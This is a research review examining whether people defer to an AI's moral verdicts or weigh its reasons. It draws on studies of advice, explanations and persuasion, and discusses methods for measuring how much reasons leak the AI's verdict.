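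The AI with reasons moved people significantly more than the AI without them. In the paper's table of comparisons, the two AI groups differ by 0.31 on a conformity index where lower numbers mean more agreement. That is 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology. The table also shows no significant difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority. The text reports a large, significant difference between those two groups but then describes them as equivalent. In the table, the large difference is between the human majority and the AI without reasons, and the averages in the text match the table.

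A more serious problem is that Venerina and colleagues define their conformity index in two different ways. In one place, it is the proportion of the 12 dilemmas on which a participant gave the same unpopular answer as the AI. In another, it is the average distance between a participant's answers and a set of "predicted" answers taken from the control group, and they treat a small distance as a sign of conformity. But if the predicted answers came from people who answered alone, a small distance means that the AI hardly influenced the participant, and the result would be the reverse of what the researchers report.

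Other details are unclear too. The paper describes the choices as binary, but the questions in its appendix use a scale from 1 to 5 to rate actions. It describes the AI's answers as deontological, meaning they follow moral rules even when that means more deaths. Yet one of its two examples of the AI's reasoning favours the option that saves more people, and the researchers conclude that the AI made participants more utilitarian.

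The interviews after the experiment suggest that the reported direction of the effect is right. People who had heard only the AI's answers called it a soulless machine or said it needed more training. People who had also heard its reasons were more respectful. One thought it knew more about morality than he did, and another reconsidered an action she had thought categorically wrong. But the researchers chose these quotations as illustrations and did not analyse the interviews systematically.

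Participants also wrote down each answer privately after giving it aloud. In the group with the human majority, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 percent for the AI that didn't. So people who agreed with the AI were not just being polite. Venerina and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasons changed people's moral judgments. They may be right, but someone who defers to an AI she considers better informed would also write down the same answer.

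Each group had only about 41 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.25 standard deviations. The researchers also did not test whether either AI group differed from the control group. The bare verdicts may have had some influence that the reasons increased, or no influence, or they may have moved people away from the AI's judgment, as the absurd reasons did in the laptop study. Because of these problems, the experiment doesn't outweigh the other two, but it is a reason to doubt that they settle the question.

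### Do verdicts that seem wrong need reasons more?

If the result is real, it may be because people accept a bare verdict when it seems reasonable but want a justification when it seems wrong. We would expect this if people accept advice that seems good enough. A strange verdict is itself grounds for doubt, and a reason can make it seem less strange.

The other two experiments count against a simple version of this explanation, since they also included unpopular verdicts. Most people reject pushing the stranger off the bridge, yet 77 percent endorsed it after ChatGPT recommended it without an argument. Participants in the laptop study initially leaned well towards the generous option, but they moved towards the selfish one after reading a recommendation without an argument. Venerina and colleagues even included a version of the footbridge case among their dilemmas.

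But their participants heard the AI give one unpopular answer after another. A person who hears one surprising verdict may wonder whether she has missed something, but after six or seven she may well conclude that the AI is broken. Several participants who heard no reasons said much the same in their interviews.

In the second study by Landes and colleagues, by contrast, a run of useless advice did not make the AI less persuasive. But the advice that followed always came with sensible reasons. Perhaps an AI with a bad record can still persuade people if it gives good reasons, and loses its influence only if it gives a bare verdict, which would explain both results. Researchers could test this by repeating the study with the good and useless versions of AdviceAI, each giving its final recommendation either with or without reasons. If this explanation is right, the reasons should matter much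 more for the useless version.

The Russian experiment could also partly test whether unpopular verdicts need more support. If they do, the reasons should have made less difference on the 6 dilemmas where the AI gave the generally accepted answer than on the 12 where it gave an unpopular one. The paper does not report this comparison. It would not be conclusive, because nearly everyone may agree with the accepted answers whatever the AI does, leaving little room for reasons to increase agreement.

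### Tasks with a right answer

Outside morality, an AI's persuasive effect sometimes comes mostly from the reasons it gives. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that tried to change their minds. Their confidence in the theory fell by an average of 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers instructed the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned arguments, it still maintained that the theory was false, but confidence fell by only 3.8 points.

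That is close to a verdict-only condition, though the AI replaced the evidence with stories and appeals to empathy. In a second study, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. So the verdict seems to have had little effect, even with stories to support it. Costello and colleagues also found that the full conversations reduced belief more among people who trusted AI more, but still reduced it by about 11 points among people with fairly low trust.

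The contrast with the laptop case makes sense if reasons persuade people mainly by telling them something new. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory has probably never heard the specific evidence against their version of it, but the laptop's seller already knows about the promise and the money.

Reasons can also increase agreement without improving judgment. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to an innovation challenge with no AI, with an AI's recommendations alone, or with recommendations and written explanations. According to the consultancy Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, evaluators agreed with the AI about 75 percent of the time with or without explanations, compared with 54 percent when they had not seen its recommendations.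 But the explanations made them more likely to follow a recommendation to reject an entry, and they rejected more entries that a panel of four experts thought worth pursuing. The overall agreement rate hid this effect, and an average over several moral dilemmas could similarly hide that reasons increase agreement with one kind of verdict but not another.

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from images with help from AI, and found that the effect of reasons depends on who reads them. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a wrong diagnosis from the AI reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6 percent on its own and by 21.1 percent with a written explanation. A correct diagnosis helped them more when it came with an explanation.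 Lay people evidently followed the AI more closely when it explained itself, whether or not it was right. They also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

The physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8 percent when they saw only a diagnosis and by 17.7 percent when they also saw an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations do help experts in some settings. In a radiology experiment, Spitzer (2026) found that physicians' diagnoses were 7.2 percent better when the AI set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only its answer.

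People who judge the laptop case have made and broken promises themselves, and they don't need an AI to tell them what is at stake. In this respect they may be more like the physicians than the lay people looking at skin lesions, which could be why the reasons added so little to the verdict. An AI's reasons might add more on moral questions that require specialist knowledge, because they would contain facts that most readers don't know and cannot easily check. Landes and colleagues suggest that people may also be particularly likely to defer to an AI on dilemmas in medical ethics, where the details are complicated and the outcomes uncertain.

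## What do people conclude when they see reasons and no verdict?

The laptop and footbridge experiments had no reasons-only condition, but several experiments outside ethics did. In a nutrition quiz, people who saw only an AI's reasons gave better answers and later did better on new questions without help. In a task about house prices, where it was unclear which price the reasons supported, many people ignored them.

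### The nutrition quiz

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), which predates ChatGPT's release, tested whether people learn from an AI's advice. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. The advice came from a simulated "Meal Assistant" that was always right, though the instructions described it as right most of the time.

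The quiz covered eight facts, with three questions on each. Participants answered one question unaided, had some form of help or feedback on another, and then answered the last one unaided. The last question tested transfer by applying the same fact to new meals. Gajos and Mamykina scored each gain as a fraction of the possible gain, so a person who went from 60 to 80 percent correct scored 0.5.

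They tried three kinds of AI help, each in its own experiment. For comparison, the same participants had no AI help on some facts and found out only whether their answer was right.

| Help from the AI | Participants | Gain during help | Same question, no AI | Gain on the later question | Later question, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
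| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while they had it, but only the explanation without a recommendation left them better at judging new meals by themselves. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with 270 or 300 new participants (they report both numbers) and got the same result.

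Their explanation is that a recommendation lets people skip the thinking. Someone who reads "choose the salad" can simply do so, while someone who reads only that avocados are a significant source of fat has to notice which meal contains avocado and draw the conclusion herself, which may help her remember the fact. Consistent with this, people who enjoy mental effort learned more from explanations alone than people who don't (0.39 against 0.26), though the two groups learned about equally without AI.

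The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Gajos and Mamykina did not measure how hard anyone thought, and they never randomly assigned people to see or not see the recommendation within one experiment. One of their results also complicates this account. On some facts, participants answered without AI, then read the same explanation and were told whether they had been right. With only two meals to choose from, this gave them the answer as surely as a recommendation would have, yet they learned about as much (0.32 to 0.35) as people who saw only the AI's explanation.

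So knowing the answer does not stop people from learning why it is right. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on a test more carefully than an optional suggestion, or trust a human expert's explanation more than an AI's. If so, people failed to learn in the first two experiments partly because of how they treat AI advice, and not only because the recommendation gave away the answer.

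Later research suggests that people can also learn when the AI shows its recommendation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had 628 people choose exercises for others. Everyone with AI help saw a recommendation, but some read why the recommended exercise was suitable, and others read why it was better than the one most people would have picked. Those who read the comparison became better at choosing unaided. However, when the AI recommended a worse exercise, both groups followed it 58 percent of the time.

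People can learn from verdicts without reasons. In *Tool and Trainer* (2025), novices practised diagnosing cancer from scans with an AI that marked each nodule and gave the probability that it was malignant, but did not describe the features that made the nodule suspicious. When they later read scans without help, they outperformed novices who had practised without AI. They had presumably worked out what dangerous nodules look like. Good performance on new cases therefore does not prove that people learned from reasons the AI gave them.

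Explanations also do not always help people learn. In the user study *Confident Teacher, Confident Student* (2024), an AI's predictions alone improved people's answers as much as predictions with explanations did, but neither improved the answers people gave after the help stopped.

### Evidence for every option

A reasons-only condition can include reasons against the AI's own answer as well as reasons for it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always says which decision is right and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller argues that AI tools for important decisions should be more like Prudence, because a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. He calls this approach Evaluative AI.

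In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared it with two alternatives. They had 302 people judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw the same facts about each house, such as its age and location. They also saw a chart of how strongly each fact counted for or against a price, according to a statistical model. The researchers chose six houses that the model got right and six that it got wrong.

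| What people saw from the model | Agreed with it when it was right | Agreed with it when it was wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its predicted price and the evidence on that price | 82% | 74% | 0.290 |
| The evidence on its predicted price, but not the price | 59% | 54% | 0.295 |
| The evidence on all three prices, but no prediction | 76% | 53% | 0.267 |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth, so a lower score is better. People who saw the evidence on all three prices did slightly but significantly better than the other two groups.

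Le and colleagues measure over-reliance by how often people agreed with the model's mistakes, and this agreement was about 20 points lower when people did not see the prediction. But people who never saw the prediction can't have relied on it, so those who matched the model's mistakes may have been misled by the same features of the house or by the model's evidence. The study had no group that worked without help, so we don't know how often people would have made these mistakes anyway.

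People who saw only the evidence on the hidden prediction agreed with the model almost equally often when it was right and when it was wrong. Hiding the prediction made them less likely to agree with the model, but no better at telling its good predictions from its bad ones. People who saw the evidence on all three prices agreed with the model over 20 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

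To find out why, Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence about a hidden prediction often ignored the evidence and judged the house from its features. Their chart showed that the location strongly supported the prediction, but not whether the predicted price was low or high. In the laptop case, this would be like reading that the uncle's feelings matter a great deal to the decision, without learning which decision they support.

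That makes it a poor reasons-only condition, because people can't weigh a reason if they don't know what it supports. The nutrition quiz avoided this problem because anyone who knows that avocados are fatty can see which meal that favours. But the clearer it is what the reasons support, the more easily people can guess the AI's verdict.

Evidence on every option can also mislead. The correct answer for one house was a high price, but the evidence pointed towards a medium price, and all the participants who saw it chose medium.

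In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) tested Miller's idea with all four conditions of the full design. He had 375 people in Germany estimate, from 20 characteristics such as age and education, the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Some had no help, and others saw an AI's probability estimate, its evidence for and against, or both. A fifth group could click to open the evidence, as Miller recommends.

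The average Brier score was 0.200 with no help, 0.185 with the evidence only, 0.173 with the recommendation only and 0.201 with both. It was 0.230 in the group that could open the evidence. These differences were not statistically significant.

The evidence improved the average score when people saw it alone but worsened the score when they also saw the recommendation. The interaction was 0.043, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.09. The two kinds of help may have interfered with each other, but chance could also explain the result.

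Help could improve the estimates only slightly, because the AI itself scored only 0.178 and 44 percent of the people without help did better. Kornowicz also measured accuracy rather than agreement with the AI, so although the study had the right groups, its results don't show whether the evidence alone led people to the AI's answer.

When participants described how they had decided, those without help mentioned an average of 3.1 of the 20 characteristics, while those who saw only the evidence mentioned 1.7. The second group may have let the AI decide which characteristics mattered. A reasons-only condition removes the AI's conclusion, but people can still defer to the AI about what to consider.

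In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested how much evidence people need before they say yes. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people also saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation said yes on weaker evidence than people without help. This shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation.

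People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people without help, and Benk and Miller conclude that they kept a similar threshold. The results don't establish this, because the estimated shift in that group was 0.09 on the researchers' scale, with a confidence interval extending to about 0.21, so the shift could have been as large as the 0.19 that a bare recommendation produced. It is also unclear whether the lower threshold was worse, since people without help were very reluctant to say that a theme was present.

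Seeing several options can also distract people from the case. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), some participants who saw a list of possible treatments complained that the AI gave opposing suggestions with similar confidence. The researchers suspect that the list drew attention away from the patient, but only six of the 158 people who left comments made this complaint.

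### When speakers leave out their conclusion

Hovland and Mandell (1952), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conclusion-Drawing by the Communicator and by the Audience*, had students listen to a talk about devaluing the currency. The speaker stated the conclusion in one version and left the audience to draw it in the other. The net shift towards his position was more than twice as large when he stated the conclusion.

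*Standpoint Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* (O'Keefe, 1997) pooled the results of later experiments and also found that messages with a stated conclusion were more persuasive on average. Those messages correspond to the combined condition in the AI experiments, and messages without a stated conclusion correspond to the reasons-only condition.

Deference could explain this, since people learn what the speaker thinks when the speaker states a conclusion. But they also learn which side the argument supports. Some of the students may not have worked out that the talk favoured devaluation, just as people in the house-price task could not tell which price the evidence supported. So if people agree less when they see only an AI's reasons, the researchers should check whether those people understood which option the reasons favour.

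### Party leaders and policy arguments

Political scientists have come close to the full design on questions that involve values as well as facts. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*. The study randomized whether Americans learned the position of their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, and whether they read arguments and evidence against that position. The leader's position came without justification, so it resembled a bare verdict.

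A person can follow her party and still listen to arguments, though earlier research had suggested that party loyalty might prevent this. According to *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking*, Cohen showed in 2003 that group identity strongly influences people who are unaware of it. Hill and Huber found in 2019 that people who learn how each party voted on a bill move towards their own party's side.

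Tappin and colleagues found that both the leader's position and the arguments changed people's attitudes. MIT Sloan (2023) quotes Rand as saying that learning the leader's position did not make people ignore or discount arguments on the other side. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand writes that people treated the two as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the results.

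This is good evidence that a verdict from a trusted source does not stop people from weighing reasons. It is weaker evidence about what happens when an AI gives a verdict and then defends it, because the leader's position and the arguments supported opposite sides. In the laptop case, the equivalent would be for the AI to recommend the internet sale and for participants then to read the case for the uncle. Reasons and a verdict can win over the same people only when they support the same side, so their effects may add up in politics and still overlap in the laptop case.

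People who dislike a politician may also move away from whatever he recommends, a reaction that an AI's verdict may not provoke. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that in experiments on COVID-19 messages, endorsements from partisan figures often made people less willing to get vaccinated, while nonpartisan information and expert guidance often made them more willing. Some people may react to AI as they do to a politician they dislike, and the average for a verdict-only group would then understate how much many of its members defer.

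### Counterarguments to moral judgments

An experiment in Japan used moral arguments but did not separate them from a verdict. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 about two trolley dilemmas, the footbridge case and the switch case. In the switch case, a person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save five.

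An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against it from five perspectives. The participant read the argument aloud and judged the dilemma again. About 32 percent of participants reversed their judgment in the switch case and 37 percent in the footbridge case.

This was a combined condition, with both reasons and a verdict, because participants could easily have taken the counterargument as ChatGPT's own verdict. Those who had said the sacrifice was inappropriate read that it was appropriate, and vice versa. The researchers explained only after the experiment that they had prepared a counterargument to either answer and that the AI had not judged anyone to be wrong.

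Tamura and colleagues argue that participants evaluated the content of the counterarguments instead of deferring. General trust in AI did not predict who changed their answer, but finding the dilemma difficult did. In the switch case, people who were less confident in their first answer were also more likely to change it.

These results don't rule out deference. A person who finds a question hard has more reason to follow someone else's answer, and she may trust this particular text without trusting AI much in general. Among the older participants, those who switched in the footbridge case scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests. They may have deferred, or they may have weighed the argument and been unable to think of a reply.

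Some of the switching may also be ordinary drift, because every participant saw a counterargument. A move from 3 to 4 on the scale counts as a switch, and someone who is nearly undecided could easily make that move without any argument.

Researchers could use the materials to create a real reasons-only condition by keeping the considerations from the five perspectives and removing the sentences that assert what is appropriate. One group would see this version, another would see only the assertion, and a third would answer twice with nothing in between.

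### Provable answers and moral ones

Even a well-designed reasons-only condition may give different results in ethics than in tasks with a provable answer. In one such task, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Many people say there isn't enough information because they don't know whether Linda is married.

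Anyone who follows this argument has to accept its conclusion, no matter who offered it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave people arguments against their own answers to problems with demonstrable solutions. Many switched to the correct answer, and hardly anyone switched to an incorrect one. The arguments didn't show how confident their author was, and people who were unsure of their first answer were no more likely to switch than people who were sure.

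The nutrition quiz was similar in this respect. Once a person knows that avocados are fatty and sees which meal contains them, they have little left to consider. And because the Meal Assistant was always right, people who agreed with it were also right.

The reasons in the laptop case don't settle the question as a proof would. A participant can accept everything the AI wrote in favour of the internet sale and still think that the seller should keep the promise. She gives the promise more weight than the AI did, and she can do that without missing a step in the argument. We should therefore expect people to reach the AI's verdict less reliably from moral reasons than from a proof, even if the reasons are good and people read them carefully.

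Moral arguments also seem to differ from the arguments about provable answers, which led people mainly in one direction. People moved towards whichever option GPT-4o's recommendations and reasons supported, so if the seller's question has a right answer, some of that advice moved people away from it.

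## Can reasons be shown without giving the verdict away?

An AI's reasons for selling the laptop online usually make it obvious that the AI recommended doing so. People in a reasons-only condition may therefore defer to a verdict they were never shown. Leakage is the extent to which reasons given without a verdict reveal the AI's verdict. Researchers can measure and reduce leakage, but they can rarely eliminate it without removing part of the argument.

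### How the verdict leaks

The most obvious clue to the verdict is that the reasons all point one way. Few people recommending the uncle would list the market price, the extra $100 and the uncle's likely understanding.

A single reason can give the verdict away. In the nutrition quiz, "Avocados are a significant source of fat" nearly reveals the answer when only one meal contains avocado. Gajos and Mamykina wrote their explanations to include only what mattered for choosing one meal over the other, so nothing in them could support the wrong meal.

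A text that mentions both options can still reveal the AI's verdict through the selection and order of its reasons. If it opens with three sentences about the $100 and mentions the promise only in its last clause, readers will infer that the AI thought the money mattered more. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) relies on a similar inference in its rules for labelling people's chatbot prompts. Under those rules, a person who asks only for the main arguments on one side of a political question counts as taking that side, even if the prompt makes no claim.

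Wording can also convey approval or blame. "Accepting the market price" and "going back on your word" may describe the same sale, but readers would expect the first from an adviser who approves of it and the second from one who doesn't. Under the labelling rules, a loaded term such as "climate hoax" counts as a hint of the writer's stance, but an emotive tone doesn't, since someone can call the immigration debate exhausting without taking a side.

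### Asking readers to guess

Researchers can measure leakage by showing a separate group of readers the case and the reasons, then asking what the AI concluded. Participants in the main experiment should not answer this question before they judge the case, because the question would make them think about the AI's verdict.

If half the texts support each verdict, readers who guess at random will be right 50 percent of the time. We can define leakage as 2 × (accuracy − 0.5), which is 0 when readers do no better than chance and 1 when they are always right. If they are right 90 percent of the time, leakage is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. We would get the same score if 80 percent of readers could tell what the AI concluded and the other 20 percent guessed at random.

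The check needs texts for both verdicts because readers may simply guess whatever they think themselves. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| | Guess "internet" after reasons for the internet | Guess "internet" after reasons for the uncle | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons reveal the verdict | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.8 |
| Readers guess their own view | 20% | 20% | 50% | 0 |

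In the second row, 80 percent of readers would sell to the uncle and assume the AI agrees with them, whatever they read. If the researchers had tested only the reasons for the uncle, they would have found 80 percent accuracy and calculated a leakage of 0.6 for a text that revealed nothing about the verdict.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when language models replaced the readers. The models had to predict how another model would classify texts. On several datasets they were right more than 70 percent of the time without seeing any explanations or examples, apparently because they classified the texts themselves and gave their own answers as predictions. A leakage check should therefore include some readers who see only the case, to show how well they can guess the verdict without reasons.

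It should also include readers whose text states the verdict outright. If they score only 0.9, inattention is probably lowering everyone's score. Poché and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for another reason. When they replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", an explanation that just gave away the real name beat every other explanation of its type, so a high score did not mean that an explanation was informative.

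Leakage of 0.8 could account for most of the apparent effect of reasons. In the strong-reasons example, the verdict alone and the reasons alone each raised agreement by 20 points. Suppose 90 percent of the reasons-only group think the AI chose the internet sale and 10 percent think it chose the uncle. If a guessed verdict moves people as far as a stated one, toward whichever option they guess, these guesses would raise agreement by 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points, leaving only 4 points for the reasons.

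That is close to a worst case, because a guess is less certain than a statement and many people may never wonder what the AI thinks until a researcher asks them. But a study that didn't measure leakage could not rule it out.

### Measures from language-model research

Researchers who evaluate AI explanations have a closely related problem. They want to know whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer, but an explanation can help just by repeating the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to adjust for this.

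Hase and colleagues have an observer, usually another language model, predict the answer three times: from the question alone, from the question with the explanation, and from the explanation alone. The explanation's effect is the observer's accuracy with the question and the explanation minus its accuracy with the question alone. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. They average the effect separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then take the simple average of the two figures.

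For example, suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 mislead the observer and lower accuracy by 10 points. The ordinary average is a gain of 17 points. The leakage-adjusted score is (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 points, because it weights the two groups equally, however many explanations each contains.

Explanations usually give the answer away. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people do this about 85 percent of the time for commonsense questions, and about 97 percent of the time when the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another. They don't regard this as a fault, since a good explanation will often make the answer obvious.

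Studies with human participants can use the same grouping. Researchers could write twenty sets of reasons about the laptop, measure the leakage of each, and see whether the less leaky sets are as persuasive as the others. This comparison would be inconclusive because a weak argument may both leak less and persuade less. In a better test, researchers would write pairs of texts that contain the same considerations, one in neutral wording and one in loaded wording, and randomly assign half the participants to each.

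Language models can screen the drafts. *Stance Drift* (2026) prompts one model to write an argument for a given stance without mentioning the option, then prompts a model to identify the stance from the argument. But human readers should still check the texts that pass. In the 2020 study, three of the researchers acted as the observer and could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that their language model had classed as non-leaking. Current models would probably miss fewer clues, and may notice some that people don't.

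Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, addressed a different weakness, which is that an explanation can predict the answer without adding any information. They compare each explanation with a "vacuous" one that merely combines the question and answer into a statement. In the laptop case, it might be "The seller should sell the laptop on the internet for $300." One model sees only this statement and assigns a probability to the answer. A second model sees the statement and the reasons, and does the same. The score is

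REV = log P(answer | reasons and vacuous statement) − log P(answer | vacuous statement).

If the reasons raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the score is log(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means the reasons added nothing, and a negative score means they counted against the answer. A positive score doesn't show that the answer is right, because an explanation can add information that supports a wrong answer.

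A model that has just read the answer should already be almost certain of it. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *RORA* and show that leakage can still inflate the score. On a set of yes-or-no questions, relevant facts written by people scored −0.04 on REV, while a sentence that only stated the answer scored 0.15. The leakage-adjusted score did not help because it is undefined when every explanation leaks.

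Jiang and colleagues' alternative works better. It uses a small model to find the words that give the answer away, rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and trains an evaluator to ignore them. On this measure, the facts scored 0.115 alone and 0.119 with the answer attached, while the answer alone scored 0.038. Jiang and colleagues concede, though, that the parts of an explanation that give away the answer are usually hard to separate from the parts that inform.

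The vacuous text is the most useful thing to borrow from REV. Another group in the laptop study could read only "There are good reasons to sell the laptop on the internet for $300". If the actual reasons persuade no more people than this sentence does, participants are probably responding to which side the text supports, not to its arguments.

Researchers can also avoid leakage by giving everyone the verdict and testing the reasons on a different case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), observers always saw a model's answer to one question and then predicted its answer to a similar one. Seeing the model's explanation as well eliminated between 11 and 37 percent of their errors, depending on the model. Participants in the laptop study could predict what the AI would recommend if the uncle had already turned down another laptop. But this would measure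 how well the reasons convey how the AI decides, and participants could predict its recommendations accurately while disagreeing with them.

### What the argument supports and what the AI recommends

Someone who reads that the extra $100 could pay for a course learns that this consideration favours the internet sale. She needs to know that to weigh it, since people in the house-price task ignored evidence when they couldn't see its direction. But she hasn't learned that the AI recommends the internet sale, so she has no verdict to defer to.

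A guess-the-verdict check should therefore ask which option the considerations support and which option, if any, the AI itself recommends. An ideal reasons-only text would score close to 1 on the first question and close to 0 on the second.

Reasons can in principle be shown without giving away a verdict, because people and chatbots can argue for things they don't believe. Landes and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write reasons for both sides of the laptop case, so neither text reveals GPT-4o's own verdict. But participants who see only one of the texts don't know this, and would naturally assume that an adviser who argues for the internet sale also recommends it.

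### Telling readers that the side was assigned

Researchers could tell participants that a computer chose at random which side the AI would argue for. This can be true in a study with reversed conditions. Participants would still know which side the reasons support, but they would have no grounds for treating the reasons as a sign of the AI's own verdict.

Unfortunately, people tend to treat an argument as evidence of the writer's opinion even when they know the writer had no choice of side. Jones and Harris (1967) had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and judge what the writer thought of him. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, even students who knew the side had been assigned judged that the writer of a pro-Castro essay had a relatively favourable opinion of Castro. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) replicated the effect in *Many Labs 2*. People may find it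 easier to believe that a chatbot has no opinion of its own, but researchers would have to test this.

Telling people that an AI was assigned a side can also make them suspicious of its reasons. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. Among people who received no notice, attitudes moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling the chatbot as AI made almost no difference, no doubt because nearly everyone already knew. But when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it had to argue for, attitudes moved by only 6.3 points.

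The notice also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its persuasive purpose, so we can't conclude that half of its influence came from deference to its apparent opinion. People who saw the notice found the conversation more manipulative and reported arguing back more. They may have stopped trusting the chatbot's facts or examined its arguments more critically, and either would make the reasons themselves less persuasive.

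An experiment that separated some of these elements points towards general suspicion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some Americans that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two studies with 3,208 people, warnings cut the chatbots' influence by about 48 percent. In the second study, some warnings also named the side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both estimates have margins of error of more than 3 points, so naming the side may have had some effect, but there is no sign that it accounted for the reduction.

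Neither experiment tested a neutral notice about random assignment, which would probably cause less suspicion than a warning about manipulation. A moral experiment could give such a notice to a random half of the reasons-only group and ask everyone what they think the AI recommends and how much they trust its factual claims. If the notice reduces both agreement and the belief that the AI endorses the conclusion, but doesn't affect trust in the facts, some of the original agreement probably came from deferring to a guessed verdict.

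### Editing the reasons

Researchers can also change the text itself. Neutral wording is the easiest remedy, but some moral words have no neutral equivalent. Replacing "going back on your word" with "selling to someone else" removes the blame, but it also removes the promise, which is the main reason to sell to the uncle. "Breaking a promise" is probably as neutral as the text can be while still mentioning the promise.

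Presenting the considerations in random order stops readers from assuming that the AI put the most important one first. This works for a list, but not for an argument in which each step depends on the one before. If every consideration supports the same verdict, readers can infer that verdict whatever the order.

Adding considerations on the other side hides the verdict better, though readers may still see a balanced text as partisan. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports why people disliked some AI answers to political questions. They complained of advocacy in 22 percent of the balanced answers they disliked and 27 percent of the one-sided answers they disliked. These figures exclude answers people liked, so they don't show how often balanced answers seem partisan in general.

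A bigger problem is that balancing the reasons can remove the AI's best one. Suppose the AI argues that a promise matters less when breaking it would barely harm the other person. This argument weighs the two sides against each other, so it gives the verdict away. If the researchers delete it, participants get a fair list of considerations but not the argument that might have convinced them. If they then disagree with the AI, the researchers learn little about whether its reasons were good.

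Reasons phrased as questions can still give the verdict away, even though they may seem less like advice than claims do. Asking what the uncle would lose if he had to find another laptop is a leading question, like "Why is immigration so bad for wages?", which the labelling rules treat as taking a side. Questions also keep the information in the reasons. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) reports positive REV scores on all three datasets for Socratic rationales for rewriting negative thoughts. Participants also have to answer the questions, so their own answers may persuade them more than anything the AI contributed.

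Even training a model to avoid leakage may not help much. When Hase and colleagues penalized one of their models for giving its answers away, the proportion of leaking explanations fell only from about 86 to 75 percent. They also found that leakage was the best predictor of how highly people rated an explanation, so participants may think less of reasons once researchers have removed every clue to the verdict.

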